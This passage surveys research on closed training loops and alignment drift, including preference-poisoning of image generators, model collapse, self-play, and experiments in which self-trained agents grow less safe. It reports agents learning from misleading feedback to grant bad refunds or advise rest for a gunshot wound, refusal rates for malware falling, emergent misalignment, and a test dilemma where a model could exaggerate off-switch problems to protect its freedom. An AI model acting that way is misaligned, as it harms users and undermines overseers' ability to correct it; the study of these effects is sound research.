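An attacker can do more damage by choosing which preferences to reverse. In Wei and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, simulated users liked planes best and trucks least, and the attacker could reverse 20% of the recorded preferences between pairs of pictures. When the attacker picked the pairs at random, the generator still made a reasonable number of the favourite pictures. When an algorithm picked the most harmful pairs, the generator made mostly pictures from the three least popular classes. Picture quality did not noticeably fall, so a check on quality alone would have missed the change. Adding real pictures moved the generator's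 output back towards the real mixture of classes, but not towards what users preferred.

The attacker had to learn the honest users' preferences before selecting against them. A hostile filter may therefore supply as much information about what people want as a helpful one.

People's preferences may also change in response to the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that preferences move slightly towards the model's current outputs in each round. If the model trains only on selected outputs, the loop can settle on any one of them, with people's preferences fully adapted to it. It settles on an output that has a large enough initial lead in both the model and people's preferences. The model is then perfectly aligned with people's final preferences, even if it got there partly by changing them.

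In one simulation, users began with a preference for planes, and the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. But these runs hardly test the effect of changing preferences, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and the output was already moving towards what users liked. Fixed preferences would probably have led to much the same result.

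When 90% of each round's data came from a fixed reference set, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference data, the loop has a single end point wherever it starts. But at the simulation's preference strength, the proof requires selected outputs to make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, compared with 10% in the simulation. They say their constants are worst-case values, so the loop may well have a single end point under much weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

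The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten classes to each keep at least 8% of the output. Reference data concentrated on suitable classes achieved this when it made up only a third of the training data, while data spread evenly over all the classes failed to do so even when it made up half.

### Demons by chance

In all of these loops, somebody has to do the choosing. Leighton (2026) asks in *Will a Large Complex System be a Maxwell Demon?* whether physical demons can arise without a designer. Leighton counts a system as a demon if at least one of its parts absorbs heat from its surroundings on average. The second law permits this if the part uses up information it shares with the other parts, which together must give off at least as much heat.

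Leighton drew the interactions between the parts at random. With two parts, the chance of a demon was one-half. For parts that vary continuously and interact weakly, Leighton's formulas give a chance of about 7% with ten parts and 0.3% with twenty, and the chance keeps falling roughly exponentially as parts are added. For parts that are either on or off, it falls much faster, to about one in a million with six parts. Yet biologists have found apparent demons in the molecular machinery of living cells. Leighton concludes that large demons must come from some process of selection.

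This does not show that a useful filter is unlikely to appear in a large group of AI agents, because nobody chooses the agents or their interactions at random. Agents trained to work together might well learn to check one another's work. But however such an internal checker arose, it could use only the information the group already had about people's wishes.

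## What experiments on closed training loops have found

Theorems about learning loops don't establish whether a model in a real loop will become more or less aligned, so researchers have run loops and measured the results. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls a model self-improving if no human labels or corrects its data during training, even if a teacher model or an outside verifier takes part. Many of the experiments measured only how well the model does its tasks, which doesn't show whether it became more aligned, since a model can get better at mathematics while becoming more willing to help a fraudster.

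### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model trains on its predecessor's outputs, later models lose the rarest parts of the original data and their outputs become less and less varied. This is called model collapse.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether model collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a large collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for its successor. The models' error on unseen stories grew from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when each successor trained on the new stories and all the earlier ones.

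The successors trained on both old and new stories also had more data. To check whether this explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained other models on equally large collections of only new stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the old stories evidently mattered.

Their mathematical analysis uses a simpler learner, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If its error after training on the original data is one unit, replacing the old data with new data adds another unit every round. If the replacement data grow in proportion to the number of rounds, round i adds about 1/i of a unit. If the learner keeps all the data, round i adds at most 1/i² of a unit.

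| Rounds | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by growing amounts | All data kept (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The error grows without limit if new data replace the old, even in growing amounts, but it never exceeds 1.65 units if the learner keeps all the data. Keeping old data was less effective in one of the other experiments, in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces. The error still rose when they kept all the data, though much more slowly than when they didn't.

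If we take the original stories as the reference distribution, error on unseen stories equals D(π*||P) plus a constant, so the models that lost the old stories drifted away from the reference. But the stories are not a standard of good behaviour, and none of these models had any safety training to lose.

Model collapse also doesn't look much like a gas gaining entropy. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on small photographs and replaced the data in every round. The early models made new pictures, while the later ones mostly copied pictures from their training data. The estimated entropy of the training data fell consistently over the rounds. The generated pictures tended to be less original when entropy was lower, and choosing more varied training data slowed the decline.

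### Rise and fall in self-play

The later paper by Wang and colleagues, from September 2026, followed a self-play loop for 15 rounds, using the R-Zero method with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One copy of the model writes mathematics problems and gets the most reward when the other copy's answers to a problem agree with each other about half the time. As in the earlier example with 100 questions, the other copy learns to give the answer it already gives most often.

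Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4, levelled off, and declined from round 9. Someone who saw only the first four rounds would have drawn the opposite conclusion about self-play from someone who saw only the last six.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the model's outputs and two measures of their variety. All three fluctuated, and none predicted the decline. Their "learnable information gain" measure was a better predictor, reaching zero in round 3. The experiment measured only mathematical accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model became less safe.

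Whether and when accuracy falls seems to depend on the method. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *J-Zero* that R-Zero and a similar method got worse after two rounds, while their own method, which also retrains the judge, was still improving after ten. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that concluded that self-play collapses unless developers control which data enter the training set and tie the rewards to something real.

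In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), one model writes programs, a computer runs them, and another model learns to predict their output. Both models start with random parameters and train on nothing else. The second model still becomes steadily better at predicting natural data. This is clear evidence that models can gain capability in a loop without outside data, although nothing in such a loop depends on what people want.

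### The twenty-round experiment

The most direct evidence that alignment declines in a closed loop comes from the February 2026 paper in which Wang and colleagues proposed their trilemma. They ran agents based on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, through 20 rounds of two kinds of loop. In one, a questioner agent wrote questions for a solver agent, and reinforcement learning updated both. In the other, agents discussed a topic and saved summaries of what they had learned to a memory.

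They tested every round in two ways. One test used 50 harmful requests with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. A judge scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The other test was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that check whether a model gives true answers or repeats common falsehoods.

With reinforcement learning, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, the attack succeeded more often, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. With shared memory, resistance to the attack declined more slowly but truthfulness declined faster.

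All of these alignment measures got worse, so the experiment supports the claim that such loops can make a model less safe. But the attack already worked well at the start. A score of 3.6 is 65% of the way from harmless to extreme, and 4.1 is 78%. The scores also measure how the model behaves when someone is deliberately trying to break its safeguards, which may change more or less than its behaviour towards ordinary users. Wang and colleagues report sizeable fluctuations between rounds in the reinforcement-learning loop, so safety there may not have declined in every round.

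A bigger problem is that the experiments did not include the same loop with outside correction, or a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the same model. The theory attributes the decline to isolation, but the scores would fall in the same way if any further training tended to overwrite the model's refusals.

A later survey, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), suggests another possible cause. If nobody supervises a model's intermediate reasoning, self-play may reinforce unsafe reasoning that happens to produce rewarded answers. This is plausible, but it depends on what the loop rewards. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), for example, describes a loop designed to make the model safer with each round. The model plays both attacker and defender, and the training returns to attacks that the model previously failed to resist.

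### Is the loop to blame, or the fine-tuning?

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the missing comparison. It examines models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Running the code can show that an answer is wrong, but not whether people would want the model to write that code, so the loop is open for programming but closed for safety.

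All the models Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after this training, while most task scores rose. For example, one 7-billion-parameter model went from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of mathematics problems. They also trained two models for 200 steps and tested their safety every 10 steps. Safety trended downward in both, but they smoothed the trend lines, which would hide brief recoveries.

They then looked for the cause. The tasks and solutions from the self-play contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the model had not simply learned from bad examples. Next, they used ordinary fine-tuning to train the original model to imitate the correct solutions. On a safety test, 52.25% of the resulting model's responses were safe, compared with 63.5% after self-play.

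So ordinary fine-tuning did more damage than the loop that had produced the data. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and the decline in self-play may be another case of this. Shao and colleagues call their comparison preliminary, and it did not include a model trained on programming tasks from outside the loop. Still, it makes isolation a less convincing explanation for the decline that Wang and colleagues measured.

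The damage was also partly reversible. Shao and colleagues gave another self-trained model 1,000 examples of safe responses paired with worse ones, and its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal tested whether a model drifts when its fine-tuning involves no loop and neither rewards nor penalises alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-instruct on Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and gave it dilemmas in the form of emails during training. In one, the model could give legislators an honest assessment of a proposed off-switch for AI, or exaggerate the technical problems to protect its own freedom.

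The Llama model hardly changed. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, drifted more, but its misalignment rose and then fell as training continued. Clymer and colleagues don't know why the two models differed, and they call the results inconclusive. If neutral training always eroded alignment, the Llama model should have drifted too, and GPT-4o mini should not have recovered.

The data may not have been entirely neutral, though. One of the researchers writes in published working notes, *alignment drift notes*, that Alpaca-GPT4 might train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless "a bit". That could have hidden some drift. The researcher also warns that a model answering such emails may know that someone is monitoring it, or may treat the dilemma as a role-play.

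### Learning from a flawed signal

Some of the most striking failures happened in loops that received a misleading signal from outside. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversations between customers and a service agent with fixed parameters, which kept a record of its actions and the ratings it received. They gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for most of the first 60 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

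The ratings pushed the agent towards one particular behaviour, and a single event was enough to start the change, so it looks nothing like gradual random decay. Isolation can't explain it either, because the ratings came from the (simulated) customers, and the agent would probably have behaved better without them.

In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote the agent's memory records themselves. The records for a medical agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that calming users down nearly always satisfied them, while sending them to an emergency room almost never did, because some had turned out not to need it. The agent's instructions defined success as a high satisfaction score. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, the agent recommended rest and deep breathing. None of the models tested behaved unsafely in these scenarios when the memory was empty.

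The experimenters chose the records, so this test shows what misleading feedback can do but doesn't measure how often real feedback is that misleading. The feedback also didn't affect every model equally. When asked about a similar wound, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services and explained that saving a life mattered more than the satisfaction score.

An agent can also get better at its task while refusing fewer harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a programming agent summarise its strategies over three rounds of real software problems. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%, but when they gave it those strategies and asked for harmful code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references rather than rules raised the rate to 66.9%. In another system, an automated search reorganised the steps agents followed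 to write code. The new procedure included choosing the best of three solutions, which for a harmful request could mean the most complete malware. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Training data can push a model in a similar way. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then sometimes gave misaligned answers to a set of eight test questions. Comparison models showed almost no such misalignment, including one trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Since the comparison models had been fine-tuned too, the result depended on what the model was learning to do, not on fine-tuning alone.

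### Keeping constraints during self-improvement

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to detect drift while a model improved its own work. They had Qwen3-8B repeatedly attempt 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. The tasks were split evenly between programming, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. Their software checked each attempt against constraints, such as valid code and no invented facts, and was designed to stop a task if the results drifted too far.

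Average scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The model broke no constraints in programming or mathematics, but there were 170 violations on the truthfulness questions, more than half of them fabrications. This makes sense, because a program can check whether code is valid more easily than it can detect an invented fact.

These results come from runs with the safeguards switched on, so they don't show what an unsupervised loop would do. Sahoo and colleagues also used people's judgements of drift to set up the detector, so the loop was not closed. The results do show that a model can improve over repeated cycles without breaking the constraints that a program can check.

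The detector combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistics of the answers into an index of drift. The index fell or stayed level in 121 tasks and rose in 68, so there was no common direction. It is an imperfect measure of misalignment, because correcting a wrong answer also changes its meaning and wording. Some of the paper's figures are unreliable. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and only the second matches its count of 173 out of 189.

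### Long conversations between models

A conversation between two models is also a loop, since each reply becomes part of the next prompt, but it normally changes no parameters. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, so they could measure how far apart two replies were.

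When copies of one model talked to each other, their replies settled into a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Repeating a debate with different random choices led to a similar end point, as did giving both speakers a neutral role instead of having them argue for and against. When different models talked, each moved towards the other's usual style, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku changed little and influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

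One of their statistics gives only weak support for the claim that the models end up in separate regions. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. Every model scored above 1, which they take as evidence of separation. But the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical sets of end points would score 2. Half of the eight reported scores are below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence that the end points are real.

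Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this pattern "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's positive tone.

These conversations resemble a Markov chain approaching its stationary distribution. They drift in a fairly predictable direction and then settle in a state that depends on the model. That state may be harmless, like Claude's gratitude, or harmful. A model whose conversations tended towards flattery would flatter more and more until the flattery reached the level where its conversations usually settle. Since the parameters stay the same, a new conversation would begin without any of that drift.

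### How to test for monotone drift

A better experiment would give copies of one model equal amounts of different kinds of training. Some copies would train only on their own outputs. Others would do the same but also receive new human judgements of safety in every round. A third group would train on outside data that carries no information about what people want. If the copies trained only on their own outputs declined no faster than the third group, fine-tuning alone would be enough to explain the decline. If they declined faster, and human judgements prevented the faster decline, isolation would be a much more likely cause.

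The experiment should also include copies that start out badly aligned. If isolation always reduces alignment, these copies should get worse too, unless they are already as bad as they can be. If a loop instead pulls models towards an intermediate level, as in the two-state model, the badly aligned copies should improve.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared different starting points in ordinary training. Researchers trained some copies of a model on documents about aligned AI and others on documents about misaligned AI, then put them all through a later stage of training similar to that of a commercial model. Afterward, the two groups still differed on tests that resembled the documents. They were about equally aligned on tests of ordinary chat, and on tests in which they acted as agents, they were no different from a model trained on neither set. The later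 training was not a closed loop, but a similar comparison of starting points would work for one.

Testers should measure capability separately, so that they don't mistake a broken model for a misaligned one. The *alignment drift notes* also suggest asking the model what its developers would want it to do. If it still answers correctly but behaves worse, it has kept the information about people's wishes but stopped acting on it. The data processing inequality doesn't predict that kind of decline. If it can no longer answer correctly, the loss of information that Wang and colleagues describe becomes a more plausible cause.

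The tests also have to be large. Suppose about 90% of a model's answers are safe, and that share falls by half a percentage point every round. If testers score 1,000 independent answers per round, chance alone will typically shift the difference between two successive scores by about 1.3 points. The measured score would rise in about 35% of rounds despite the steady decline. Averaging over 40 separate runs would reduce that 35% to about 1%, but would test only whether the average declines. To test with the same precision whether each run declines in every round, testers would need about 40,000 answers per run in each round.

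The loops should also run for many rounds. The self-play loop that peaked in round 4 did not begin to decline until round 9, and the service agent's behaviour was stable for more than 50 rounds before it changed.
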